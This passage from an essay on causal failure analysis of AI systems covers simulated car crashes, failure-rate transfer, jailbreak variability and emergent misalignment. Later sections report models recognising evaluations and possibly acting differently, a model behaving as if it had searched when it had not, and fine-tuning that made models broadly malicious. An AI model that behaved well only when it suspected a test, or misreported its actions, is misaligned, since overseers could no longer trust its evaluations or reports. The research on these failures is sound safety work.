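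Obstacle 3 is an INUS condition, an indispensable part of one sufficient set, although another set would also have produced the failure. Obstacles 1 and 3 resemble the two matches, because the failure still occurs if only one of them is removed. One complete sufficient set is enough to reproduce a failure, but avoiding it requires removing at least one condition from every sufficient set.

Testers have to simulate removals to find the second kind of explanation, because they can't always work it out from a full list of the first. Extra obstacles can help the car, for example by pushing it onto a safer line, so a set that produces the crash on an otherwise empty track may not produce it when other obstacles are present. If extra obstacles never helped, and {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} were the only sufficient sets, testers could tell from the list that removing obstacle 5 alone would also prevent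 the crash, since both sets contain it.

"Prevents the crash" also has a narrow meaning here. Elimelech and colleagues count two crashes as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle, because they want to explain the specific crash that happened. In one of their scenes, removing an obstacle made the car crash somewhere else. Under the definition of Yaacov and colleagues, such a removal would count as avoiding the failure, even though the car still crashes.

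### How well the search works

Checking every set of obstacles quickly becomes impractical. A scene with 19 obstacles, one of which has to stay, has 262,144 sets that could be removed. Yaacov and colleagues reduce the work by estimating each obstacle's degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains it. In the example, obstacle 3 has a responsibility of 1/2, because it makes a difference only together with obstacle 1.

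The algorithm tries 50 random removals of obstacles, uses the ones that changed the outcome to estimate each obstacle's responsibility, and ranks the obstacles. It then removes them in that order until the crash disappears, and checks whether removing fewer would have been enough. A poor ranking makes the search slower, but the result is still a valid explanation because the algorithm confirms it by simulation.

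They tested this in two simulators, LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive, each with its own neural controller. LiteRacer had 12 track configurations and MetaDrive had three. Each configuration had 100 failing scenes, 20 for each number of obstacles from 15 to 19. They used only scenes in which the car had observed every obstacle, and they did not let the algorithm remove the obstacle the car hit, since that would trivially prevent the crash.

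In every setting, the guided search needed fewer simulation runs on average than an exhaustive search that tries single obstacles first, then pairs, and so on, but the reduction varied widely. On one long, narrow LiteRacer track with 18 obstacles, the average fell from 447 runs to 97. On the curved MetaDrive track with 19 obstacles, it fell only from 340 to 324. Guidance can also increase the number of runs. In the earlier study by Elimelech and colleagues, which looked for sufficient sets, exhaustive search took a median of 64 runs in scenes with six obstacles, and the guided search that also minimised its answer took at least 137. With 15 obstacles and 200 random trials, guidance cut the median from 1,152 runs to 399.

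Yaacov and colleagues also tested whether a necessary explanation helps to find a similar scene in which the failure does not happen. They used a third of a fixed number of runs to find necessary explanations and the rest to try moving only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared this with random search, which shifts obstacles at random and keeps the closest successful scene, and with DeCaF, which learns from earlier passes and failures where a passing scene is likely to be.

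In LiteRacer, random search succeeded every time, and so did the method based on necessary explanations, while DeCaF sometimes failed. The methods differed more in MetaDrive. With 100 runs per scene, the numbers of successes in 100 scenes were:

| MetaDrive track | Necessary explanations | Random search | DeCaF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | 87 | 74 | 59 |
| Mixed | 80 | 60 | 54 |
| Straight | 74 | 38 | 27 |

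The advantage over random search shrank on some tracks as the number of runs grew. With 300 runs per scene, random search did slightly better in one setting, the curved track with 18 obstacles, where it succeeded in 18 of 20 scenes against 17.

The clearer benefit was that the new scenes stayed closer to the original. On a short, narrow LiteRacer track with 19 obstacles, the average distance from the original scene was 0.42 with necessary explanations, 0.67 with DeCaF and 1.03 with random search. DeCaF came closer in one setting, and it was about equal to necessary explanations when runs were scarce. These averages leave out every scene in which any of the three methods failed, so they are weak evidence about the hardest scenes. A smaller change is more informative because, if a tester moves ten obstacles and the crash disappears, any of the ten might have mattered.

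### Choosing what to vary

All of these results depend on which variables the analysts chose and which values they allowed. Elimelech and colleagues kept the shape of the track fixed, so a sharp bend could never appear in an explanation, even if the car would have driven past the same obstacles safely on a straight road. They also left out obstacles that the car had not yet observed when it crashed, warning that an explanation could otherwise include them.

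Treating an obstacle as either present or absent also loses information. A follow-up paper, *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), describes a crash that removing any one of five obstacles would have prevented. All five therefore have a responsibility of 1, although only three of them make up the sufficient explanation. The paper then lets obstacles move and redefines responsibility as 1 / (1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change involving that obstacle that alters the outcome. The three obstacles in the explanation now get estimated scores of 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55, and the other two get 0.38 and 0.36. Allowing a richer set of changes thus separates obstacles that had tied for most responsible in the same crash.

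Some inputs have no natural "absent" value. Elimelech and colleagues need a neutral setting for each input, and for image classifiers they give the example of painting a pixel black. Black pixels are hardly neutral for a detector that has trouble in the dark, because blacking out parts of a street scene to see which ones mattered would add some of the darkness that causes the misses.

These studies also assume that nothing in the simulator varies except the scene, so the same obstacles always produce the same drive. On a real road, with noisy sensors and gusts of wind, removing obstacles 1 and 3 might only make the crash less likely, and testers would need many repetitions to detect the change.

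### Estimating effects without an experiment

Testers cannot always change the condition they are interested in, because they may have only recordings or the condition may be one they cannot control, such as snow. A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network whose arrows all run from causes to effects. If the arrows are right and the data cover the relevant variables, analysts can use the network to calculate the effect of an intervention without carrying it out.

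Gansch, Putze and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems*, show why this matters with a camera-based object detector that misses 5.5% of objects. Objects are often bright in sunshine and dim in snow, and the weather also affects detection directly. Their numbers imply a miss rate of only 4.8% among bright objects, so an engineer might decide to brighten every image. But the same numbers imply that making every object bright without changing the weather would raise the miss rate to about 5.9%. Bright objects are missed less often in the data because they mostly appear in good weather. In the paper's example, a processing step that brightens images raises the miss rate to 5.66%, while one that shifts brightness towards the middle lowers it to 5.39%.

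The other example compares this approach with fault trees, a standard method in which engineers trace a failure back to combinations of simpler events, assumed to be independent. On real roads, these events often depend on each other. Heavy traffic makes it more likely that something blocks the view of an object, and it also directly impairs one of the sensors. Judging by the recorded associations, eliminating blocked views would cut misses by a factor of 2.49. The calculated effect of intervening to eliminate them is smaller, a factor of 1.97, because traffic and object size account for some of the association.

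The method doesn't require access to the network's weights, but it does require a correct diagram. Gansch and colleagues prefer to have experts draw it, so the calculation can be wrong if the experts overlook a cause. They also invented the probabilities in their examples. The examples therefore show that confusing association with intervention can lead engineers to make a harmful change that they expect to be an improvement, but not how often this happens in practice. Gansch and colleagues say that the method still needs validation on real data.

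### Harm is a causal notion

Even an analyst who wants to state only the conditions of failure may bring in causation by using the word "harm". Saying that a system harms someone in 1% of cases under condition C means that the system, and not something else, made that person worse off. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that developers should give quantitative guarantees that AI systems meet a formal safety specification. It points out that a rule against harming people would first need formal definitions of harm and causation.

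On a common definition, an event harms you if you would have been better off without it. Beckers and colleagues object that this definition, like the simple test for causes, gives the wrong answer when a backup would have produced the same outcome. In their example, borrowed from an earlier author, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball would have killed him. The heart attack surely harmed him, even though he would have died anyway.

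Under one proposed definition, an event harms a person if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than both some alternative outcome and a default. The default is meant to separate harming people from failing to benefit them. If the default is what a waiter can expect, a customer who leaves no tip harms the waiter in the United States, but not in a country where nobody expects tips.

In one of their cases, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car on a highway, and the driver, Bob, would need 10 seconds to take over. The system steers into the safety fence, and Bob suffers a minor injury. His injuries would have been much worse if it had done nothing. The actual-cause test holds fixed that the car did not hit the stationary car, just as it held fixed that Billy's rock missed. With that fixed, Bob would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve caused his injury.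 If the default is that he arrives uninjured, the system harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues add a stricter category of harm for cases in which the alternative would not have been even worse. The swerve does not qualify if the only alternative is to do nothing. But Bob claims that he could have avoided both the fence and the car if the system had alerted him. If alerting the driver is an option, and Bob is right about his driving, the system strictly harmed him. The definition does not settle this dispute, because the answer depends on which options are listed, which is again a choice of variables.

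Comparing outcomes person by person can also produce strange rankings. *Counterfactual Harm* (2025) shows with an example about tuberculosis treatment that if the aim is to minimise harm relative to what would otherwise have happened, pairwise comparisons of several treatments can go round in a circle. The same could happen with three versions of a driving controller and three equally common kinds of scene:

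| Quality of the outcome (3 is best) | Scene 1 | Scene 2 | Scene 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Version B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Version C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Replacing A with B, B with C, or C with A makes things worse in only one scene out of three. A company that approved each update because it harmed fewer people than it helped would therefore return to its original version after three updates. Comparing average outcomes avoids this problem, because the average is the same for all three versions.

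Analysts can avoid much of this by counting collisions or injuries instead of harms, as ISO does with its criterion of a given number of accidents per kilometre. But Bob's minor injury then counts against the system even if the swerve saved his life.

### What advocates of mechanisms reply

An advocate of mechanistic explanations can accept that all these methods identify causes and still find the answers unsatisfying. Engineers cannot remove obstacles from real roads, so they have to improve the controller, and knowing that obstacles 1 and 3 mattered does not tell them what the network did wrong in response. The best reply is that engineers can still use the sufficient set to improve the controller. Yaacov and colleagues suggest keeping the obstacles in that set and varying the others to generate more crashes of the same kind, which is valuable when crashes are rare. Engineers could then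 train the controller on those scenes and test it again without finding out what had been wrong.

Another reply is that the supposedly mechanism-free accounts rely on unstated mechanisms. The equations for the bottle give the right answer only because they include which rock hit it, a fact about the process between the throw and the breakage. Elimelech and colleagues similarly rely on knowing that the car builds up its path step by step from what it observes. This reply is correct, but it implies that a little knowledge of the process outside the network can be enough. Difference-making claims can also add up to something like a mechanism. In the second example by Gansch and colleagues, traffic acts on the detector along two routes, and they calculate that 82% of the effect of heavy traffic runs through one of the sensors directly. Each link in such a route is a difference-making claim. Anyone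 who insists on a mechanism for every link will also need mechanisms for the smaller links inside it, and at some point will have to accept a link without one.

Dalrymple and colleagues think that a better understanding of an advanced AI's mechanisms could support stronger safety bounds than testing alone. They warn that such a system might recognise features that occur only in tests and behave well whenever it sees them. Interventions in the test environment would then show only what affects its behaviour during tests, a problem that does not arise for a car that cannot tell a simulator from a road.

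Finally, an explanation of one crash is too specific to be a failure condition. "Obstacles 1 and 3 in this scene" describes a single case, as does a saved image in which the detector missed someone. Engineers still have to describe the pattern in general terms, such as "two obstacles close together just after a bend", create new scenes that fit the description, and check that the car crashes more often in them than in similar scenes that don't fit it. If it does, the description is a failure condition, at least for that controller on those tracks.

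## Whether failure rates carry over to new settings and new models

People usually measure a failure rate in one setting and rely on it in another. A company tests its pedestrian detector in one city and sells it in a different one, or tests a language model before releasing it to millions of users. Someone who specifies failures by conditions alone will want to reuse the measured P(F | C), the probability of failure F under condition C. Someone who thinks specifications should include mechanisms will ask why that probability should be the same in the new setting.

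### Changes in exposure and changes in the rate

The overall failure rate is a sum of exposures multiplied by conditional rates, so a forecast can go wrong because either of them changes. A change in exposure is easy to handle. The pedestrian detector missed 0.001 of people by day and 0.01 by night, or 0.0028 overall with 20% of encounters at night. In a city where 40% of encounters happen at night, it would miss

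0.6 × 0.001 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.0046

Researchers in machine learning call this covariate shift. *Model Transferability With Responsive Decision Subjects* (2021) defines it as a change in how common different inputs are, while the probability of each outcome given the input stays the same. An analyst can then reuse the old test results by weighting each one by its condition's share of encounters in the new setting divided by that condition's share in the old one. A night encounter gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 and a daytime encounter 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. In 10,000 encounters in the first city, the detector missed 8 people by day and 20 by night. After weighting, these count as 6 and 40, or 46 in 10,000 as before. Weighting cannot help with a condition that never occurred in the old setting. For example, a company that has tested only in cities without snow has no results in snow to weight.

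Reweighting also fails when P(F | C) itself changes. Suppose that in a third city 20% of encounters happen at night, as in the first, so the analyst predicts a miss rate of 0.0028. But the night rate of 0.01 was an average. In the first city, a fifth of night encounters happened on unlit roads, where the detector missed 0.046 of people, and the rest on lit roads, where it missed 0.001:

0.2 × 0.046 + 0.8 × 0.001 = 0.01

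In the third city, three fifths of night encounters happen on unlit roads:

0.6 × 0.046 + 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.028

The overall rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.028 = 0.0064, more than twice the prediction.

P(F | C) for night has nearly tripled if the analyst records only day and night. If the analyst also records street lighting, the failure rate within each condition is unchanged and only the exposures differ, so ordinary reweighting gives 0.0064. The finer condition corrects the forecast without anyone needing to know whether the detector misses people because of low contrast or motion blur.

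However, choosing to split night encounters by lighting required a reason, since they also differ in weekday, district and rain. Splitting them by weekday would probably have left the forecast at 0.0028. An engineer who suspects that the detector relies on contrast knows to ask about street lamps before the cars reach the new city. A search through labelled recordings could also show that lighting matters if they included enough unlit roads.

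With results from both cities, analysts can work out how much of the change in the failure rate comes from different conditional rates and how much from a different mix of conditions. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) describes a method that compares the two sets of conditional rates on a mix of conditions found in both settings, and attributes the rest of the change to the different mix. The result depends on which conditions the analysts recorded. The method would attribute the whole rise from 0.0028 to 0.0064 to the conditional rates if they recorded only day and night, but to the mix if they also recorded lighting. A large unexplained change in the conditional rates can therefore be a sign that a variable is missing.

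*Beyond Reweighting* (2024) argues that the observed differences between two settings help predict the unobserved ones, though they don't account for the whole change. For example, if a new city has very different rain and traffic from the old one, it would be unwise to assume that it matches in everything else.

The same problem affects comparisons of real crash rates. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) discusses an analysis of 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver. Comparing their crashes per mile with those of human drivers is valid only if the comparison accounts for differences in geography, road type and operating conditions.

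### What has to stay the same

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when a causal effect measured in one population also holds in another, which they call transportability. In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to use the result in New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment has the same effect at each age in both cities, they can weight the age-specific effects from Los Angeles by the ages of New Yorkers:

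P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

where z is age and the asterisk marks New York.

Now suppose nobody measured age, and z is language skill, which has no effect on the outcome but varies with age. If New Yorkers differ in skill only because they learn at a younger age, the average treatment effect is the same as in Los Angeles, and reweighting by skill would introduce error. If they differ because they are older, the Los Angeles result needs adjusting. Pearl and Bareinboim show that data on treatment, skill and outcome cannot distinguish these cases.

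An analyst can make the same mistake with headlights. Suppose drivers in the first city use headlights only at night, so the detector's miss rate is 0.01 with headlights on and 0.001 with them off. Another city requires headlights at all hours. An analyst who reweights by headlights will predict a miss rate of 0.01 there, because every car has them on. If headlights don't affect detection by day and the cities are otherwise alike, the true rate is still 0.0028.

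Pearl and Bareinboim keep track of such assumptions by drawing a causal diagram and marking every variable whose mechanism might differ between the two populations. Leaving a variable unmarked assumes that the same process determines it in both. If analysts have to mark every variable, they cannot transfer anything. Pearl and Bareinboim write that justifying a transfer "requires knowledge of the mechanisms, or processes, through which population differences come about".

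Pearl and Bareinboim use "mechanism" to mean whatever function determines a variable from its causes. Their formulas work even if nobody knows that function, so their use of the word does not support requiring a known mechanism. Analysts have to know where two cities differ (for example, in street lighting but not in how the detector responds to it), but they do not have to know what the network computes. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that even knowing where populations differ is more demanding than drawing a causal diagram for a single population.

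Part of the assumption is easy to guarantee for a learned system. If a company installs the same weights, cameras and software in both cities, the detector will respond to any image in the same way. The miss rate can then differ only because the cameras capture different images, so at the level of single images, moving to a new city changes only the exposure. But no camera captures the same image twice, so analysts still need broader conditions under which the images from the two cities are similar enough. Retraining removes the guarantee because it changes how the detector responds to an image.

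*Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) uses stability to look for causes. A causal model's predictions generally stay accurate when someone intervenes or the environment changes, while other models' predictions can become very inaccurate. The method therefore uses data from several settings and keeps the models that predict equally well in all of them, which very likely include the causal model. For example, if the miss rate with headlights on varies from city to city but the miss rate on unlit roads stays near 0.046, road lighting is a better candidate for a cause than headlight use.

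This approach suits the view that people can test a causal claim without specifying a mechanism. But it needs settings that differ in the right ways, since data from ten cities with the same headlight habits could not separate the effect of headlights from that of darkness. It also assumes that the causes lead to misses in the same way everywhere. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (2023) mentions a related idea, that only a few causal mechanisms change between settings. That is plausible for a detector that moves to a new city, but less so for a retrained network, whose weights may all change at once.

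### Driving models in unfamiliar places

A study of driving systems shows how a suspected mechanism can lead to a better condition. In *Don't Test Where You Trained*, Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026) found that 89.6% of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a standard benchmark for models that plan a car's path from recorded sensor data, lie within four metres of a training scene, so a model could do well by remembering the place. They re-split the data so that training and test scenes came from separate areas, trained each model once on each split, and compared the results on 7,941 scenes that neither split had used for training. Models trained on the original split might still have seen the places in those scenes on other drives.

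| Model | Score, original training | Score, separate areas | Scenes that scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 87.5 | 81.4 | 5.4% → 10.6% |
| Latent TransFuser | 81.0 | 77.2 | 12.1% → 15.1% |
| DrivoR | 93.2 | 89.7 | 2.7% → 5.5% |
| Ego-MLP | 64.3 | 62.8 | 28.4% → 30.1% |

Ego-MLP receives no camera or other sensor data about its surroundings, so it cannot recognise a place. Its small loss gives a rough idea of how much the different training sets matter for reasons other than place recognition.

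Poh and colleagues then divided the scenes by whether a training drive in the original data had passed within five metres in the same direction. In scenes where one had, DiffusionDrive scored 6.9 points higher with the original training than with training on separate areas. In the other scenes, the difference was 0.7 points. The original training had mostly improved the model's driving in places it had already seen.

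The maps that some of the models draw also support the explanation that the models memorise places. After the original training, DiffusionDrive mapped roads that its sensors could not see almost as accurately as visible ones. After training on separate areas, it was clearly worse at mapping the hidden roads. But an operator can use the condition "no training drive passed here" without accepting that explanation, because checking the condition requires only a map and the training records.

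It is not settled whether removing a city from the training data lowers a model's score there. Earlier researchers removed Pittsburgh and found no drop in DrivoR's score on a benchmark with partly re-rendered scenes. Poh and colleagues also removed Pittsburgh but tested DiffusionDrive and Latent TransFuser on recorded scenes. Both models lost about 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one elsewhere. Ego-MLP also lost 3.3 points in Pittsburgh, so memory of the city cannot explain the whole drop. Poh and colleagues did not test for the effect on re-rendered scenes.

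Testers can also change the setting deliberately. *Fail2Drive* (2026) pairs each altered route in a driving simulator with an ordinary route at the same location with equivalent traffic, so testers can see which kinds of change make a model drive worse.

### Models with equal test scores

A retrained detector can have the same test score as the old one and still fail in different places. Suppose the new network misses 0.01 of people at night on both lit and unlit roads. In the first city, this matches the old network's overall night rate. In the city with more unlit roads, the new network misses 0.0028 of people overall, while the old one misses 0.0064. An analyst who applied the old network's measured rate for unlit roads, 0.046, to the new network would overestimate its miss rate there by a factor of 4.6.

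*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test data of the same kind as the training data. The paper first illustrates the problem with a simple epidemic model. Early on, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is how quickly infected people infect others and D is how many days they stay infectious. β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 1.2 with D = 1 both give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, so they fit the early case numbers equally well. But the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is 30% with the first pair of values and 1.5% with the second.

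They then trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in the random seed. The classifiers averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on pixelated ones.

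The problem also appeared in a system that looks for diabetic eye disease. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of it and tested them on photographs from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The versions differed more on these photographs than on the standard test, although there were only 287 photographs from the new camera.

Not all failures vary in this way. D'Amour and colleagues cite a classifier for skin lesions that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. If the training data contain a misleading pattern like this, any model trained to fit them well is likely to learn it, so the absence of ink marks should remain a failure condition after retraining. If several different solutions fit the training data well, the failure conditions may depend on the random seed. Knowing why a model fails can therefore help developers judge whether its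 successor will fail too, though they can also retrain the model several times and compare the results.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. The researchers took models from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. Pretraining is the stage in which a model first learns from a large body of text. They then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models. They sampled 20 answers from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts, recorded how often the model failed to refuse each prompt, and calculated how closely pairs of models agreed from prompt to prompt.

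| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the pretraining on the same data changed which prompts worked almost as much as repeating it on different data. Even reusing the same seed on different hardware reduced the change only a little. When a model and its counterpart came from different pretraining runs, the same attack type, out of 91, was the most effective on both in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% when only the order of the safety training differed.

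Broader measurements carried over better. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked only about 7% less often on a model from another training run on the same data. The choice of data also explained roughly half of the variation in how often models failed overall, although this estimate is very uncertain. A developer who retrains a model can therefore expect a list of its worst prompts to go out of date sooner than a rate averaged over many prompts. The models had at most a billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

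Later training can also change the overall rate. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports repeating the same further training five times with different seeds. In the most extreme case, the harmfulness score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another.

### Predicting a new model's failures from old conversations

Developers can measure P(F | C) again for each new model instead of carrying it over, while still taking the exposures from the old model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last answer, had the new model write a replacement, and counted how often the replacements contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, they counted the same kinds in real traffic.

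Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000.

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in conversations from its own release, which left only the differences between the simulation and the real product. These accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so changes in exposure mattered less than whether the test reproduced the conditions of use, including the tools available to the model.

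For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same worked about as well overall as the simulation, because many of them barely changed. The simulation was better for 8 of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The main reason to measure again is that a developer does not know in advance which rates will change this much. Williams and colleagues warn that the results do not show the method would work after a large change in what models can do.

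### Being tested as a condition

A language model may be able to detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If this affects its behaviour, its failure rate may depend on the condition "the model classifies its situation as a test". This condition can hold in nearly every test but almost never in ordinary use.

Models have become good at telling tests from real use. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which the best model distinguished transcripts of the two better than chance, but not as well as people did. Williams and colleagues later asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. One group of tests came from September 2025 work by Apollo Research and OpenAI on scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its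 own goals. The two studies used different transcripts, so comparing their results doesn't show how quickly models improved.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. In the tests of scheming and of cheating on tasks, 1.2% to 26.8% of GPT-5.2's samples, depending on the group, included a statement in the written reasoning that the model was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

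It is less clear whether suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark that includes tests of models controlling simulated robots, reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of hazardous episodes in which its reasoning mentioned a possible test, and in 39% of the others. The association may not be causal, because an obviously artificial scenario could make a model both more suspicious and more careful. In one episode, the model concluded that the right answer in the test might be to refuse, but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

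In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) changed the wording of requests, which gives better evidence of a difference. When they presented requests as hypothetical, clear refusals fell by 5.8 percentage points. Wording had a significant effect in 21 of 140 comparisons on a set of harmful requests, while chance alone would produce about seven at the 5% level. Some cues may therefore make a model look less safe in tests than it is in use, so developers cannot correct for evaluation awareness by always adding a safety margin.

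Suppose the figures of 24% and 39% did reflect an effect of suspicion, and the model suspected a test in 80% of test episodes but never in use. Testers would measure

0.8 × 0.24 + 0.2 × 0.39 = 0.27

while the rate in use would be 0.39. If they could identify the episodes without suspicion, they could use those to estimate the correct rate. But if the model recognised every test, they would measure 0.24, and further tests would only make the wrong number more precise. The 3/n bound would be no help either. Three thousand tests without a failure would put the failure rate below 0.1% for situations that the model takes for tests, and set no limit for any others.

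Developers can make tests harder to recognise. In the simulated conversations that Williams and colleagues used, all three measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real traffic. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a simpler check, which compares how often a model mentions being tested during safety tests with how often it does so in real use. Beam mentioned being tested about equally often in both, except in the jailbreak tests. Neither comparison rules out that a model recognises a test without mentioning it.

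*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for such unspoken recognition inside six models. In all six, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity could separate test prompts from prompts in real use, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But the prompts also differ in style and subject, and a classifier can detect information that the model never uses. To show that the distinction affects behaviour, researchers have to alter the internal activity and see whether the model acts differently.

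## What knowledge of mechanisms has added in experiments

Researchers have altered models' internal activity in this way to study emergent misalignment, the spread of misbehaviour from a narrow training task to unrelated areas. They knew of conditions that produce the effect before anyone had worked out a mechanism in detail, so it is possible to compare what each kind of knowledge allowed them to do. In other experiments, researchers have used a network's internals to estimate how often it produces very rare outputs and to prove limits on how often it makes mistakes.

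### What the conditions of emergent misalignment allowed

In 2025, Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment when they fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, training it further on 6,000 requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. According to *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026), Betley and colleagues found the effect by accident and analysed at length when it occurs, but wrote little about its causes beyond a vague reference to a "malicious persona".

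Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated and extended the experiment at OpenAI. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions that might bring out bad behaviour, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. An answer counted as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They also had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers.

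Training on the wrong answers in any of these fields made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, while training on the correct ones did not. For example, after training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. The questions were the same and only the answers differed, so this supports a difference-making claim about the answers. When good and bad data were mixed, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause mild misalignment if the data was health advice, and 75% if it was code. A later replication, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), reports misalignment rates of about 17% to 35% across several models and fields, and finds that fine-tuning on good data rarely produced misaligned answers.

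A developer who knows only these conditions can check fine-tuning data for wrong answers and test each fine-tuned model on questions outside its field. The developer can also repair a misaligned model without looking inside it. Wang and colleagues took the model trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps with four examples each, 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. When they used correct health advice instead, 0.5% were misaligned.

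The repairs were incomplete, though. The model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one given secure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also observed an almost immediate repair at first, but found that differences in the length of the training answers explained most of it. "Trained on good answers" had partly been a stand-in for "trained on answers of a certain length", as headlights were for darkness. Once the lengths were similar, models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and repair.

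### Altering features inside the model

To look for a mechanism, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that expresses a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a large set. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity, and people can often guess what it represents from the texts that activate it most. Wang and colleagues measured how active each of the autoencoder's 2.1 million features was on the 44 questions before and after fine-tuning the model on bad data, and selected the 1,000 whose activity rose most.

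A feature might become more active only as a side effect of the training. The researchers therefore added each of the 1,000 features to the original GPT-4o's internal activity, a method called steering, and looked for the ones that made it misaligned. They also subtracted the strongest of these from the misaligned models to see whether those models behaved better. They limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers became incoherent.

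This left ten features. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm.

Ranking features only by how much they had risen would have been misleading. The toxic persona feature ranked tenth by that measure, and none of the nine features above it were among the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* likewise reports that most of the features that changed most during fine-tuning had no apparent connection with alignment. The features that did appear connected changed in the same way in every model, with those for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play becoming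 more active and those for refusal and empathetic language becoming less active.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a language model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including malicious ones, during its original training. Fine-tuning on wrong answers would then strengthen the characters who would give wrong answers, and these characters also do other bad things. This would explain why training on insecure code and training on bad health advice have similar effects. It also fits their observation that some reasoning models wrote about having a "bad boy" persona after reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers.

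The steering experiments show only that changing a feature changes behaviour, which is a difference-making claim about something inside the model. The account of how training strengthens a character and how that character then produces a malicious answer is a mechanistic claim, and much of it is still untested. Wang and colleagues call it "a plausible explanation" and say that understanding how the features interact may require a more detailed study of the network's circuits.

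Two papers from 2026 tested parts of the account. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identified persona directions in a model before a misaligned version of it existed, then intervened on them, using random directions as controls. This is a stricter test than choosing features by comparing a model before and after fine-tuning, because those features could be a product of the fine-tuning. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* examines whether components shared by several misaligned models also have similar effects on behaviour, since the same component can function differently in different models.

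Other researchers are more sceptical. *An Emergent Mirage* argues that evidence for stable internal signs of emergent misalignment is limited, and that small changes in the training data can alter the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* looks for an explanation in how similarly the original model already represents different kinds of text. If the model represents insecure code and malicious advice similarly, the spread from one to the other may be ordinary generalisation that only looks surprising to people.

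### Whether the features gave a warning

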